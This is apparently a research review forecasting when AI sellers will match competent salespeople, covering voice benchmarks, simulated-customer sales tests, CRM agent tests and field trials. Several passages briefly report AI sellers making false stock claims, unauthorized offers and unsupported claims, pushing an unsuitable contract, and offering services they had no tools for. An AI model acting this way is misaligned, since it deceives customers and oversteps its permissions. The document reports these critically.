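An interview like this resembles the part of a sale when the seller asks questions to work out whether the customer is a good fit. But the interviewer doesn't have to close a sale, and the applicant wants something from the caller, whereas in selling the caller usually wants something from the customer. Even so, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% ran into technical failures. An AI phone seller that lost 12% of its customers in these ways would have to convert the rest at a slightly higher rate than a human does to come within one tenth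 of the human's sales. Customers who never asked for a call would probably hang up more often than job applicants do.

Applicants rated the AI interviews as less natural, but 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is currently best suited to high-volume, structured roles. A call to sell an internet package fits that description fairly well, but a negotiation over a factory's software hardly fits it.

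### Delay, interruptions and accents

AI models do worse in speech than in text. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap using simulated callers and 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle or changing a flight. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The three voice agents tested, all released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31% to 51% when the caller had an American accent and there was no background noise. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%.

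Each agent had its own weaknesses. OpenAI's replied fastest, after 0.9 seconds, but it reacted to almost every sound, including coughs and remarks meant for someone else in the room. The agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, completed the most tasks but also interrupted callers the most. Accents alone reduced its performance by 38% but barely affected Google's agent. A phone trial in which nearly all the customers have the same accent could miss this kind of problem.

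Even 0.9 seconds is slow for conversation. Li and colleagues left gaps of about a fifth of a second between speakers in artificial dialogues that had to sound natural. Jabarian and Henkel note that long delays break the flow of a conversation and can make people uncomfortable. A person who has agreed to a job interview will put up with some awkward silences, but a customer may use one to end the call.

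These scores went out of date within months. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a completion rate of 84.7% on English voice tasks for GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The figure comes from Sierra, the company behind τ-Voice. If the tasks are comparable, voice agents went from completing about half of them to matching GPT-5's score in text in well under a year. A forecast for selling by phone based on the March figures would be much too pessimistic.

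AI agents still have trouble with interruptions, and callers interrupt often. Researchers have done many tests of whether agents stop when a caller cuts in, but have mostly neglected whether they then say the right thing. *IHBench* (He and colleagues, 2026) tested this second skill in five leading commercial agents, including GPT-Live-1, again with simulated callers. When callers changed their requests partway through, even the best agent gave them everything they needed in only 55% of cases. After an interruption, four of the five agents left out at least 23% of the information they were supposed to give. In a sales call, a customer who interrupted to ask about the price might never hear about the cancellation fee.

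Keeping track of requests was harder in the test than in most sales calls, because callers made five at once and some took a minute to process. But customers also interrupt when they raise objections, and handling objections was one of the weak points of the telesales agent that Kaewtawee and colleagues built in 2025.

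## Testing AI sellers on simulated customers

The people in those experiments argued, raised money and interviewed applicants, but none sold a product. Most tests of selling use language models as simulated customers. In SalesLLM, the most thorough of these tests, the best general-purpose models scored slightly above ordinary salespeople. But the results change so much with the choice of simulated customer that they are weak evidence of how AI would do with real customers.

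### How SalesLLM works

Su and colleagues wrote scenarios about consumer goods and financial services. Each has one script for the seller and another for the customer, and neither side sees the other's. The seller's script is a product sheet with specifications, a price and selling points. The customer's script describes a person, their reasons for buying and their worries. In one scenario, the seller offers a bank deposit paying up to 4%, and the customer is a mechanical engineer of about 50 who is saving for retirement but doesn't want to lock the money up.

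The customer's script also sets a willingness to buy, from 0.80 for an easy customer, like the engineer, to 0.05 for an adversarial one, who mostly looks for reasons to reject the seller. The number is only an instruction to the model playing the customer, which also gets a description of how such a buyer behaves. The seller and customer then talk for up to 20 rounds.

Two programs score the conversation. The first, a small model trained on 19,178 real marketing conversations, rates the customer's final intention to buy. It gives 2 points if the customer insults the seller, 4 for perfunctory replies, 6 for no intention to buy, 8 for possible interest and 10 for a clear intention to buy. The second, a language model acting as a judge, rates selling skill from 0 to 10. It looks at whether the customer expressed willingness to buy, agreed to a definite next step, revealed useful facts such as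 a budget, and dropped any objections. Only the customer's reactions earn credit, so a seller gains nothing by praising the product. The final score is the average:

score = 0.5 × buying intent + 0.5 × selling skill

In one conversation about running shoes, the Chinese model DeepSeek-Chat asked how far the customer ran each week, recommended a shoe and offered to place the order. The customer agreed, so the model scored 10 for intent, and its final score of 8.5 implies 7 for skill. A seller whose customers all politely declined would still get at least 3, so the score is not a conversion rate.

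Eight people with sales experience also rated 2,000 of the conversations, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the scoring is sensible, but it doesn't show that the simulated customers behave like real ones. The scoring can also reward dishonesty. DeepSeek-Chat told the runner that the right size was in stock, apparently without asking the runner's size. Su and colleagues call such unscripted details "beneficial hallucinations", but a false claim about stock could leave a real customer without the shoes they ordered.

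### Results against human sellers

For comparison, Su and colleagues recruited salespeople with at least a year of experience and had them sell in Chinese to a customer played by GPT-4o. The salespeople averaged 6.33. Five of the 15 models beat them, led by DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 with 6.74. Su and colleagues warn against reading this as parity with experts because they consider the salespeople junior to intermediate, but that description still roughly fits a competent salesperson. They did not test salespeople in English, so the only human comparison in that language is with the 24 sellers Tannenbaum recruited.

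Difficult customers lowered the scores, as they should. The average for six representative models fell from 6.79 with easy customers to 5.45 with hard ones and 4.98 with adversarial ones. But the customer's preset willingness to buy made little difference to whether the seller closed the deal. Across about 2,000 conversations, it averaged 0.33 when the customer bought and 0.31 when they didn't. Su and colleagues use this to argue that the score doesn't simply reflect the willingness set in the script. It is also a reason to distrust the simulated customers, because real people who arrive keen to buy should do so far more often than people determined to refuse.

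A smaller test allowed up to two follow-up contacts after a refusal. In one example, a customer asked for time to think about buying a fitness tracker. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, followed up with a limited-time discount, stories of happy customers and a warning about low stock, and the customer told it to stop messaging. On average, following up lowered Doubao's score in English by 0.34 points. This is a bad sign for AI sellers in long business sales, where much of the work is following up without annoying anyone.

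### How the choice of customer changes the ranking

When GPT-4o plays a customer, it gives oddly long, formal answers, and it sometimes slips back into the role of a helpful assistant and starts pitching the product or asking how it can help. Su and colleagues call this role inversion and found it in 17.44% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer. It can ruin a sales test because the simulated customer may list the product's advantages, which is the seller's job.

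Su and colleagues therefore trained their own simulated customer, CustomerLM, on more than 8,000 sales conversations. This reduced role inversion to 8.8% of turns. CustomerLM was also harder to persuade. But all its training conversations were about securities, banking or investment funds, so it may be less realistic when simulating someone buying a vacuum cleaner.

If the benchmark measured selling ability reliably, the models would score similarly with both customers. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. Squaring these figures shows that one set accounts for about a third of the variation in the other in Chinese, and 6% in English. The table shows how much some models' results changed between the two customers in Chinese.

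| Model | Score with GPT-4o as customer | Score with CustomerLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.74 (joint 1st of 15) | 7.03 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.52 (3rd) | 5.93 (joint 6th) |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.48 (5th) | 5.55 (14th) |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.01 (8th) | 7.14 (1st) |

Qwen3-Max beat the human group when GPT-4o played the customer, but came second to last when CustomerLM did. GLM-4-9B's score rose 1.13 points with the change of customer, nearly three times the best model's lead over the humans. The human group sold only to GPT-4o, so we don't know how they would have done with CustomerLM.

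CustomerLM is probably the better of the two, but a simulated customer with a realistic manner may still make unrealistic purchases. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared simulated shoppers with real ones using the same kind of shopping assistant. The simulated shoppers completed tasks about as often and in about as many turns, but they chose different products. They were also less satisfied, so simulated customers are not always too easy to please. Realism may also vary between groups of customers, since Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

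### Phone buyers who resist

*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) simulates Indian customers who resist buying a smartphone. The researchers, who work for Samsung, gave each of the 12 buyers a budget, a fear and something that could change their mind. For example, one buyer worries about electronic waste and softens when told about a trade-in and recycling program. The researchers count a sale when the buyer uses a phrase such as "okay send the link" or agrees soon after the seller mentions a payment link.

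In conversations of up to ten turns, the conversion rate ranged from 24.2% with Llama 3.1 8B to 72.6% with Phi-3.5-mini, both small models that run on a single graphics card. Teja and colleagues considered the higher figure unrealistic and preferred Llama for their controlled experiments. The same model apparently wrote both sides of each conversation, so a high conversion rate may mean that the model was easy to persuade as a buyer rather than good at selling. Implausibly, simulated buyers loyal to Apple agreed to buy a Samsung about half the time, among the highest rates in the test.

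The experiments with Llama are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. Limiting conversations to five turns reduced conversion to 10.1%, but raising the limit to 20 didn't help. Adding a store manager who could offer bigger discounts raised conversion by only about one percentage point. Even these results need caution, because the paper gives two incompatible sets of figures for role inversion. Phi-3.5-mini's rate is 0.34% in one and 13.39% in the other.

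Teja and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models. Tannenbaum later did, and reports that the best one scored 0.69. If that score is a conversion rate, the model did slightly worse than Phi-3.5-mini.

### Working with customer records

Salespeople also spend time on records of customers, quotes and deals, which companies keep in customer relationship management (CRM) software. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 19 kinds of CRM task in *CRMArena-Pro*, a study for Salesforce, which makes CRM software. For example, the agents had to check quotes for invalid product combinations or decide whether a potential customer met the company's criteria. These tasks involve no persuasion, but anyone handling a long business sale needs to do them well.

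The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained all the necessary information, and about 35% when they had to get it from a simulated user over several turns. These two figures come from different sets of company data. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58% to 30% with data from a business that sells to consumers, and from 54% to 35% with data from one that sells to other businesses. In nine of 20 failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the agent hadn't collected all the information it needed, which is also a problem for salespeople who don't ask enough questions.

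These scores are old. Huang and colleagues' 2026 journal version has the same headline results, but Salesforce researchers have since released other tests with newer models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gave 16 systems 555 tasks and checked both whether they made the right changes to the records and what they told the user. The systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 18 in the sales category. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a smaller test, GPT-5.5 completed every task for a sales development representative, who finds and qualifies potential customers. The much older GPT-4.1 completed 95%.

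The newer tests seem to be much easier, so the rise from 35% to 84% in 18 months overstates how much AI improved. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, scored 64% on CRM-Agent-Bench, whereas the larger GPT-4o had completed no more than 20% of the multi-turn tasks in CRMArena-Pro. AI systems are also still inconsistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system that Banerjee and colleagues tested, averaged 85.5% over three runs but completed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three. In a sale lasting months, occasional mistakes in the records would add up.

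### Advisers and sellers

Developers train general assistants such as ChatGPT to help the user, while a salesperson works for the merchant. The two jobs differ mainly when the product doesn't suit the customer, because a good adviser would then tell the customer not to buy it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also emphasize honesty and the user's freedom to choose. An assistant trained this way may hold back from asking for the sale and so score lower on a sales benchmark, even if it is capable of closing the deal.

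Tannenbaum looked for this pattern in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, the November 2026 audit. In 279 older conversations that began with something like a purchase request, 63 of the assistants' first replies contained a recommendation and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". The stricter sample of 56 buying requests had no such phrases either, but with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as 6%. The users also weren't on a shop's website, so there was often nothing for the assistant to add to a cart.

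The audit also covered GPT-5.4's answers to 383 prompts that companies use to monitor how AI describes their brands. The model used transactional language in 9.5% of its answers to prompts containing a word such as "buy" or "book", but in none of its answers to prompts that only asked for a recommendation. It apparently used such language only after the customer had brought up buying, whereas a salesperson would have suggested a purchase.

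None of this proves that training models to be helpful causes their passivity. Telling a model to sell can also make it a worse adviser without making it a competent seller. In Tannenbaum's pilot with five invented products, one customer thought they might outgrow an office after six months. The model with sales instructions recommended a 24-month contract over a six-month one because the monthly price was lower. It also offered to do things it had no tools for, such as shipping a cable, in four of the five cases, compared with two without the sales instructions.

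Fine-tuning may work better than instructions. According to Tannenbaum, Javo scored 7.01 on SalesLLM in English, compared with 5.73 for the model it was fine-tuned from. If fine-tuning does work better, a general assistant's low score partly reflects a habit that developers can train away, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as the limit of what AI can do.

### Using the scores in a forecast

Forecasters can use the benchmarks to rank models when the ranking holds across different simulated customers. DeepSeek-Chat beat GPT-4o by 0.6 to 0.9 points with both of SalesLLM's customers and in both languages, so it was probably the better seller. Qwen3-Max can't be ranked with any confidence.

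Researchers could also use the benchmarks to check whether AI is improving, by testing each new generation of models with the same scripts, customers and scoring. A steady rise in scores with both customers would be good evidence of progress. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is no substitute, as the CRM results show.

Forecasters should not set the date by extrapolating such scores to the human average. Five models have already passed that average in Chinese, and nobody has worked out how many extra purchases a one-point gain on the SalesLLM scale produces, or whether the number is the same for an AI as for a person. Until someone does, a score above 6.33 is reason to try the model with real buyers, and forecasters should wait for the result before moving the date by much.

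## Testing AI sellers on real buyers

In two web-chat experiments with real purchases, AI sold about as well as human staff. Both studies had authors with ties to the companies involved, and the more recent one has some inconsistent results. On the phone, AI has matched proficient sellers only in an experiment that used highly structured calls, didn't disclose that the caller was an AI, and predates current language models. No trial seems to have tested AI on long business sales.

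### Phone selling before language models

The 2019 experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* tested about the easiest phone sale there is. A bot or a worker called borrowers to offer them a loan renewal. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the offer as attractive and notes that customers responded within a minute. The bot matched proficient workers, but it had little to explain and few objections to answer.

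The researchers also varied when the bot disclosed that it was a machine. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers were told at the start of the call, some later, and some never. Disclosure at the start cut the bot's sales by about four-fifths. This left it slightly behind the inexperienced workers, who sold about a quarter as much as the undisclosed bot. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot became curt, ended the call sooner, and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Late disclosure reduced the loss, but a customer who finds out near the end of a call has little chance to act on it.

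Another early experiment, described in *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2021), gave the bot a smaller job: the repetitive first part of selling credit cards by phone. The bot made the first contact and passed anyone who seemed interested to a human seller, who tried to close the sale. Fox School of Business' *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to these mixed teams or to all-human ones. The mixed teams nearly doubled the conversion rate, and their sellers successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions that the bot had no training for.

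The best sellers gained the most. The bot spared sellers the unanswered calls and hang-ups that had filled their day, but it sent them a steady stream of serious customers with difficult questions, and the weaker sellers struggled to keep up. Luo, Jia and colleagues explain in *From Mundane to Creative* that the company limited the bot to clear scripts and kept it out of unscripted sales conversations. The experiment is good evidence that even a simple bot can find willing customers, though human sellers did all the persuading.

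### Collecting debts by phone

Choi and colleagues studied a harder kind of call, in which an online lender in China asks people to pay an overdue debt. Like a salesperson, the caller has to get a reluctant person to part with money. The lender's rule for assigning callers created a natural experiment. AI callers kept nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan, about $42, while human callers took over larger ones within six days. Borrowers just below and just above that limit should be much alike, so any jump in repayment there is probably due to the caller. About a month after the due date, the AI had collected nine percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans. After a year it was still about five points behind.

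The lender also ran a randomized experiment on debts above the limit. Half of the borrowers heard only from AI for the first five days, and the other half only from people. By day five the AI was 12 points behind. Human callers then took over all the cases and reduced the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. It hardly shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with AI were also one to two points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A first call from a weak human caller, such as an inexperienced one, did no such lasting harm. If the same thing happens in selling, an AI could do well on the first sale and still lose the company repeat business.

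The phone records suggest why the AI did worse. On the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller, but conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the AI than one made to a person. Choi and colleagues suspect that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine. Human callers also phoned each borrower nearly one more time a day than the AI did, which may explain some of the overall gap.

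Most people think they ought to repay a debt, and they may feel less ashamed of refusing a machine than a person. Customers have no such duty to buy, so humans may have less of an advantage over AI in selling than in collecting debts. But salespeople rely on promises too, for example when a customer agrees to return a signed contract by Friday.

These AI callers were also much less capable than current ones. The lender upgraded them five times, mainly to improve their speech recognition and understanding. The biggest gain came between August and October 2021, when the amount the AI collected in the first five days rose by three points, a quarter of the gap in the randomized experiment. A few more upgrades of that size might have closed the gap. But the better AI also left harder cases for the human callers, who collected three points less on day six. The lender ended up with about the same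 total, so measuring only the AI's own collections would have overstated the upgrade's value.

### A retail chatbot from 2023

Fang and colleagues found the 16.3% rise in sales in a trial in September and October 2023, with 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. About a third got an automatic message that no customer service was available, and the rest got a chatbot built on a language model. About 7.3% of the shoppers who got the chatbot bought something, compared with about 6.0% of the others, and the average order was about the same size in both groups.

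The automatic message may have annoyed some shoppers into leaving, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. The platform therefore tested the chatbot against human agents too, a comparison that matters far more for the forecast. Shoppers who got the chatbot spent 3.7% more than those who got a person and were 1.0% less likely to buy, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −8% to +6% for the relative difference in purchase rate. The chatbot would therefore have passed a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin, although the researchers didn't set a margin in advance.

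The result looks weaker when measured against the human agents' contribution. The agents raised conversion by only about 1.4 percentage points over no service. The best estimate is that the chatbot lost about 6% of that gain, but the interval allows for a loss of around 40%.

The chatbot and human agents together sold more than either alone. When the chatbot passed the problems it couldn't solve to human agents, sales were 11.5% higher than with agents alone, though the evidence for this gain is borderline. Customers don't seem to have regretted buying from the chatbot. Compared with offering no service, the chatbot did not significantly change how many orders customers returned within a year, and their ratings were slightly better.

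The average order was only about $27, and most shoppers probably needed an answer more than a sales pitch. The platform's human agents normally handled only problems after a purchase, so they may have had little practice at selling. Two of the researchers were consultants for the platform, and a third was an employee. Even so, a chatbot from 2023 sold about as well as people did in this kind of sale, and current models are much better.

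### A trained sales agent against chat staff

Tannenbaum ran the largest trial with real buyers from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no chat agent, to Javo, or to an agent with the same interface, product data and rules as Javo that ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 20 of the sites (seven hotels, five furniture shops, five vacation-rental businesses and three beauty shops), it assigned another group to the site's own chat staff. The 59 staff had a median of 25 months in the job and kept their usual hours, scripts and incentives, so they are a good match for the competent salesperson in this forecast.

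Javo converted 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with it, and the staff converted 11.20%. The relative difference was +0.5%, with a 95% interval from −5.0% to +6.0%. Javo told every visitor at the start that it was an AI. Each of its conversations cost 1.8% as much as one with the staff. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and the staff 4.43, though only about one customer in ten left a rating.

Tannenbaum also had a language model label each conversation for four selling habits, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human coders on a sample of 600.

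| Share of conversations in which the seller | Javo | Chat staff | GPT-5.2 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 81% | 61% |
| Tied the recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 72% | 58% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 57% | 39% |
| Proposed a next step | 88% | 78% | 68% |

Javo behaved much like the staff. GPT-5.2 was more passive, as general assistants tend to be, even though a trainer with nine years' experience had spent 14 hours writing sales instructions for it. Among visitors who chatted, Javo converted 21.6% more than GPT-5.2. This is the cleanest comparison in the trial, because the two chat windows looked the same until the visitor sent a first message, so the same sort of people should have used both. Tannenbaum acknowledges that a later general model could close the gap.

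Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, so the results need closer checking than an outsider's would. The paper does report a tie with human staff, though a company might have preferred a win. Auditors also checked 5,000 conversations for dishonest selling and found no unauthorized offers by Javo, three by GPT-5.2, and unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages. Returns and cancellations were no higher than on the same sites without an agent.

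### The visitors who chose to chat

The tie with human staff covers only visitors who started a chat, and the two groups of chatters may not be alike. Across all 100 sites and at all hours, 8.07% of visitors who saw Javo chatted with it. On 20 sites during staffed hours, 5.80% of visitors who could chat with a person did so. The gap may just reflect the different sites and times. Tannenbaum planned to report both rates for the same sites and hours, but the results don't include them.

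If the gap is real, it could hide a large difference in selling ability. Out of 1,000 visitors, about 81 would chat with Javo and nine of them would buy, while 58 would chat with a person and between six and seven would buy. The comparison depends on who Javo's 23 extra chatters are. If they were idle browsers who never bought anything, Javo converted nearly 16% of the rest and was much better than the staff. If they were keen buyers who converted at 15%, Javo converted only 9.8% of the rest, which is an eighth below the human rate and would fail a test that allowed a shortfall of up to one tenth.

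Tannenbaum's plan included the safer comparison of everyone assigned to each group, and a statistical method for estimating how much differences between the people who chatted in each group could have distorted the result. The paper reports no figures for either. The missing comparison matters more than the discrepancy between the 10% and 7% margins, because the result passes with either margin but might fail if everyone assigned were counted.

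The paper also doesn't report how much the human staff sold compared with no chat at all, so the AI and the staff could have tied while each adding almost nothing to sales. The human agents in the retail experiment clearly increased sales, but we don't know whether the staff at the hotels and furniture shops did.

### A strange result for the general model

The revenue figures for the whole trial seem to show that the GPT-5.2 agent was worse than no agent. Suppose the sites earned $100 from visitors who saw no chat agent. Javo raised revenue by 10.0%, to $110. That was 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent earned, so the GPT-5.2 agent must have earned about $94, or 6% less than no agent.

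Part of this could be chance. The interval for Javo's gain over no agent runs from +5.1% to +14.9%, and for its gain over GPT-5.2 from +11.2% to +22.6%. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the implied effect of GPT-5.2 could be from about −12% to +1%. Dividing one figure by the other is also only approximate, because each is an average across sites with its own weights.

A chat agent can also lose sales. A shopper who was about to book a room might ask an idle question, get a long list of alternatives and put off booking. But it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 lost sales this way often enough to reduce revenue by 6%, when a much older chatbot raised sales on the retail platform. The two trials aren't quite comparable, because the retail shoppers without a chatbot had asked for help and been refused, whereas the visitors without one in Tannenbaum's trial never saw a chat window.

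The 16.9% revenue gain is hard to explain in any case. Only the 8% or so of visitors who chatted could have noticed any difference between Javo and GPT-5.2. Tannenbaum's plan assumed that 2.2% of all visitors would buy. If that was right, and chatters bought at about the rate seen on the staffed sites, they placed roughly a third of the orders in the GPT-5.2 group. Converting 21.6% more of them would raise total orders by about 7%. For revenue to rise by 16.9%, Javo's chat customers would also have had to place orders about 23% larger, and the results don't include their order sizes. The revenue gain expected in the plan was only 1% to 4%.

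On the same assumptions, GPT-5.2 made almost no difference to the number of orders, because Javo's lead of about 7% over GPT-5.2 is close to its measured lead of 8.0% over no agent. Most likely, sales with the general model were about the same as with no agent, and the 16.9% figure is too high through chance or error. The trial is therefore better evidence that training on sales conversations helps than that general models drive customers away, because the comparison among customers who chatted doesn't depend on the revenue figures.

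### Checks that are missing from the Javo trial

Tannenbaum planned to repeat the main analysis in seven ways, including without the first two weeks, with stricter removal of automated traffic, and with one site left out at a time to show whether a few big sites produced the whole effect. The paper gives no results for any of them.

The paper reports one alternative estimate, which weights each site by its number of visitors. This estimate is +10.0%, with an interval from +5.1% to +14.9%, identical to the main one. The main method weights sites by how precise their results are and how much sites vary, so an exact match would be unlikely, and the repeated figures may be a copying error.

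An appendix refers to a "registered plan", but elsewhere the paper claims no study registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval. Outsiders therefore can't check what Tannenbaum decided before seeing the data. Many of the 100 sites also came through Tannenbaum's network of clients, and these sites tend to sell things that people ask questions about. An agent would probably make less difference on a site that sells phone chargers.

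The trial doesn't meet the web-chat milestone because the milestone requires researchers with no financial stake in the AI. Javo could also hand visitors to a human, and the paper doesn't report how often it did. If it handed most of the difficult customers to staff, the staff were partly responsible for the 11.26%. The trial still makes it likely that a trained agent is close to typical chat staff on sites like these, especially as the retail experiment also suggests this. An independent team could settle the question with a few months of traffic from busy websites.

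### Whether disclosure still costs sales

If disclosure still cut an AI's sales by four-fifths, Javo would have converted about 55% of its chats had it not disclosed that it was an AI, which is hard to believe. Disclosure must have reduced sales far less among people who chatted than it did in the 2019 calls.

Customers have probably become more used to AI since then, and the situations also differ. The borrowers in 2019 got a call they may not have wanted, and the disclosure gave them a reason to hang up. A website visitor who opens a chat usually has a question and may care more about the answer than about who gives it.

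Disclosing that the seller is an AI may also deter some website visitors who dislike AI from ever opening the chat, which is another reason to want the missing comparison of all visitors. This effect is easier to see on the phone, because someone who answers and then hangs up has clearly rejected the call.

A direct test would randomly split buyers into two groups, have the same current AI sell to both, and tell only one group that the seller is an AI. Nobody seems to have published such a test with a language model selling to real customers, and disclosure laws now make one harder to run in some places. In web chat, disclosure probably reduces sales so little that AI can still match a competent salesperson. For unrequested sales calls, the 2019 result is almost the only evidence, so a forecaster should allow for anything from a slight loss of sales to a severe one.

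### Phone selling in 2026

Most evidence on current voice agents comes from companies that use or build them. *How Agentic AI Expands Access, Coverage, and Conversion*, by Centerfield, a marketing company that runs call centers, covers 72,767 calls in May and June 2026 from people looking for car insurance. Centerfield found that AI and human agents were on par in how many callers they transferred and how many of those callers bought. AI calls lasted about 48 seconds longer but cost 83% less.

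The AI asked callers for their details, worked out whether they qualified and sent them to the right place, but it didn't close sales. Centerfield doesn't give the actual transfer and sales rates or explain how it decided which calls went to AI. If the AI got the simpler calls, matching humans would mean less. Centerfield also thinks some callers may not have realized they were talking to an AI, so this doesn't test how well AI sells when every buyer knows.

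Centerfield also compared AI-led calling with older dialing methods on about 188,000 sales leads. The AI-led calls reached 29% to 36% of people, depending on the group, and the older methods reached 12% to 18%. Centerfield attributes the difference to getting past call-screening software and doesn't claim that the AI was more persuasive. A company could sell more per lead with an AI that is worse at conversation because more people pick up, so a fair test of selling has to start when the customer answers.

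Zhang and colleagues tested AI-Salesman, their telephone sales system, by asking 30 sales professionals to play customers and choose between replies from different models without knowing which was which. The professionals preferred AI-Salesman to the untrained model in 88.5% of comparisons. None of the comparisons included a human seller, and nobody was spending money. Zhang and colleagues also report that the system raised conversion by 10% to 20% in a live business, but they don't explain what they compared it with.

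*Monologue vs. Dialogue* describes a randomized field experiment on telemarketing with 90,000 people, in which a traditional one-way message got an 18.43% higher response rate than an AI that could hold a dialogue. A better voice agent might reverse this, but the result shows that an AI has to be fairly good at conversation before conversing helps at all.

The job interviews in the Philippines are still the best independent evidence that a voice agent can handle a long call when people are told it is an AI. No independent trial from 2026 appears to have tested whether such an agent can also close a sale. The date for the phone milestone is therefore much more uncertain than the date for web chat, even though voice agents have improved quickly.

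### Which kinds of selling have trials

Research on business sales has looked mainly at AI as an assistant. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial, a large technology firm gave AI tools to a randomly chosen group of its sales and support staff, including assistants that listen to live calls. The planned outcomes include how often staff win a sale. The trial can show whether AI makes salespeople better, but a person still talks to every customer.

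The table lists the best evidence from real buyers for each kind of sale. It includes debt collection because that is the closest thing to a long-term test by phone.

| Channel and type of sale | Best evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat, cheap retail goods | Fang and colleagues, 2023 chatbot | About level with human agents | Researchers had ties to the platform |
| Web chat, hotels, rentals, furniture and beauty | Tannenbaum, 2026 | Disclosed AI about level with chat staff | Seller of the AI ran the trial, and chatters may differ |
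| Phone, structured loan renewal | *Machines vs. Humans*, 2019 | Level with proficient workers if undisclosed, about 80% fewer sales if disclosed early | Old technology and a very simple sale |
| Phone, AI finds leads and people sell | Jia and colleagues, by 2021 | Conversion nearly doubled | AI did no persuading |
| Phone, AI takes details and others sell | Centerfield, 2026 | On par with human agents | Company data, with no sign of random assignment |
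| Phone, debt collection | Choi and colleagues, AI from about 2021 | AI 9 points behind after about a month, and 5 points after a year | Old technology, and not selling |
| Phone, disclosed AI closes the sale in open conversation | None found | Unknown | |
| Any channel, against expert sellers | None found for purchases | Unknown, though AI raised more in donations than professional fundraisers | |
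| Any channel, repeat business over a year or more | None found | Unknown | |
| Business deals lasting months | None found | Unknown | |

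## Checking the record of self-driving forecasts

Trials of AI sellers show roughly how capable the technology is now. How far to trust a forecast of when it will match a competent salesperson depends partly on how accurate earlier technology forecasts were, and the best-known examples are about driverless cars. Six prominent forecasts predicted their arrival within two to ten years. The typical wait was about a quarter longer than predicted if success means a robotaxi service open to everyone in one city. It is already 2.4 times as long as predicted if success means a driverless car that customers can buy, which nobody appears to sell yet.

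### What people forecast for 2015

No prominent forecast of full self-driving by 2015 seems to exist, although people sometimes recall such a promise. The actual predictions for 2015 were more modest.

In October 2000 the US Congress passed a defense act that set a goal for a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The act referred to "remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted. The military was nowhere near a third in 2015 and still isn't. But Congress set the goal to push the armed forces along and wasn't predicting that they would reach it.

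According to CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*, Larry Burns, the head of research and development at General Motors (GM), said in January 2008 that the company planned to test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. Engadget's *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018* reported that the cars would at first drive themselves on highways and when parking, while the owner would drive on local streets. Google had self-driving cars on public roads by 2009, with people at the wheel to take over, so the industry began testing years before GM's 2015 date.

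Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in October 2014 that a Tesla would "probably be 90-percent capable of autopilot" the next year, and certainly on highways. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It could steer and change lanes on highways while the driver supervised, so the highway forecast more or less came true. Musk's 90% forecast did not mean a car without a driver. Also in October 2014, he gave 2023 as the date for a car whose owner could fall asleep and wake up at the destination.

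The dates that belong in a list of failed promises of full self-driving start in about 2017.

### The main forecasts and their outcomes

| Who and when | Forecast or goal | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, October 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned (a goal) | 2015 | Missed, and still far off |
| GM, January 2008 | Cars that drive themselves on highways | Around 2018 | Nobody sold one that needed no human backup |
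| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Musk, October 2014 | A Tesla 90% capable on autopilot | 2015 | Supervised highway driving in October 2015 |
| Musk, October 2014 | A car whose owner can sleep on the way | 2023 | Missed |
| Chris Urmson of Google, March 2015 | A son aged 11 will not need a driving license | Late 2019 | Driverless rides for a small group in Phoenix |
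| Google, December 2015 | Hopes to commercialize its technology | 2020 | Met in Phoenix |
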